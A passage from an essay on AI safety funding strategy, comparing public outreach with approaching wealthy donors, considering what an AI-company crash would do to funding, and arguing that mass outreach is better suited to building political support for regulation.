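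Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, gives one reason why awareness might still affect funding. In his talk *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), he says the world spends 100 to 1,000 times as much on AI as on safety, and predicts that safety's share will grow "as people wake up". If that share rose from one dollar in 500 to one in 250, the money for safety would double. But the increase would depend mostly on executives, shareholders and officials, few of whom are likely to learn about the danger from a Reddit advertisement.

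The expected money may also fail to arrive. In questions published in November 2026, Chen asked what would happen to AI safety funding if the leading AI companies lost most of their value. One person he consulted suggested that this might be fine, because funding would be worth much less in that world. That is plausible if the companies crash because AI has stopped improving, which would give researchers more time, but it is wrong if AI keeps improving while the money disappears. For example, Chen raised the possibility of the government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival.

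Donors whose wealth doesn't depend on AI would offer some protection against this. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest philanthropic funder in the field, has itself argued that the field needs more of them. Outreach to the general public is a poor way to find enough such donors. If a crash took away $1 billion a year, replacing it would take almost 1,500 times what MIRI's 195 new donors gave after the bestseller. A few rich people who made their money in property or medicine could give much more than those 195 did, and a charity can approach them directly.

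Public fundraising remains worthwhile for some groups even if the field as a whole has plenty of money. The new donors may favour research that suits AI companies over campaigns to restrain them, and several grassroots groups have budgets so small that $100,000 would let them hire staff.

Building political support now seems a stronger reason for most mass outreach than raising money. Money can buy advertisements, but Leading the Future had more than $100 million and still struggled with what Hashim and Irwin describe as an electorate that wants AI regulation. Politicians who vote for safety rules need voters who will approve. Mass outreach is better suited to winning over voters than to fundraising, because people who can't donate can still vote, and their votes count as much as those of wealthy donors.

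The possible financial returns are also large. In October 2026, the British government promised its AI Security Institute about $161 million in additional funding. If a $1 million campaign raised the chance of a decision like that by one percentage point, it would bring in an average of $1.6 million of public money. Nobody could detect so small a change in the chance of a single decision, so the campaigners could not tell whether they had succeeded.
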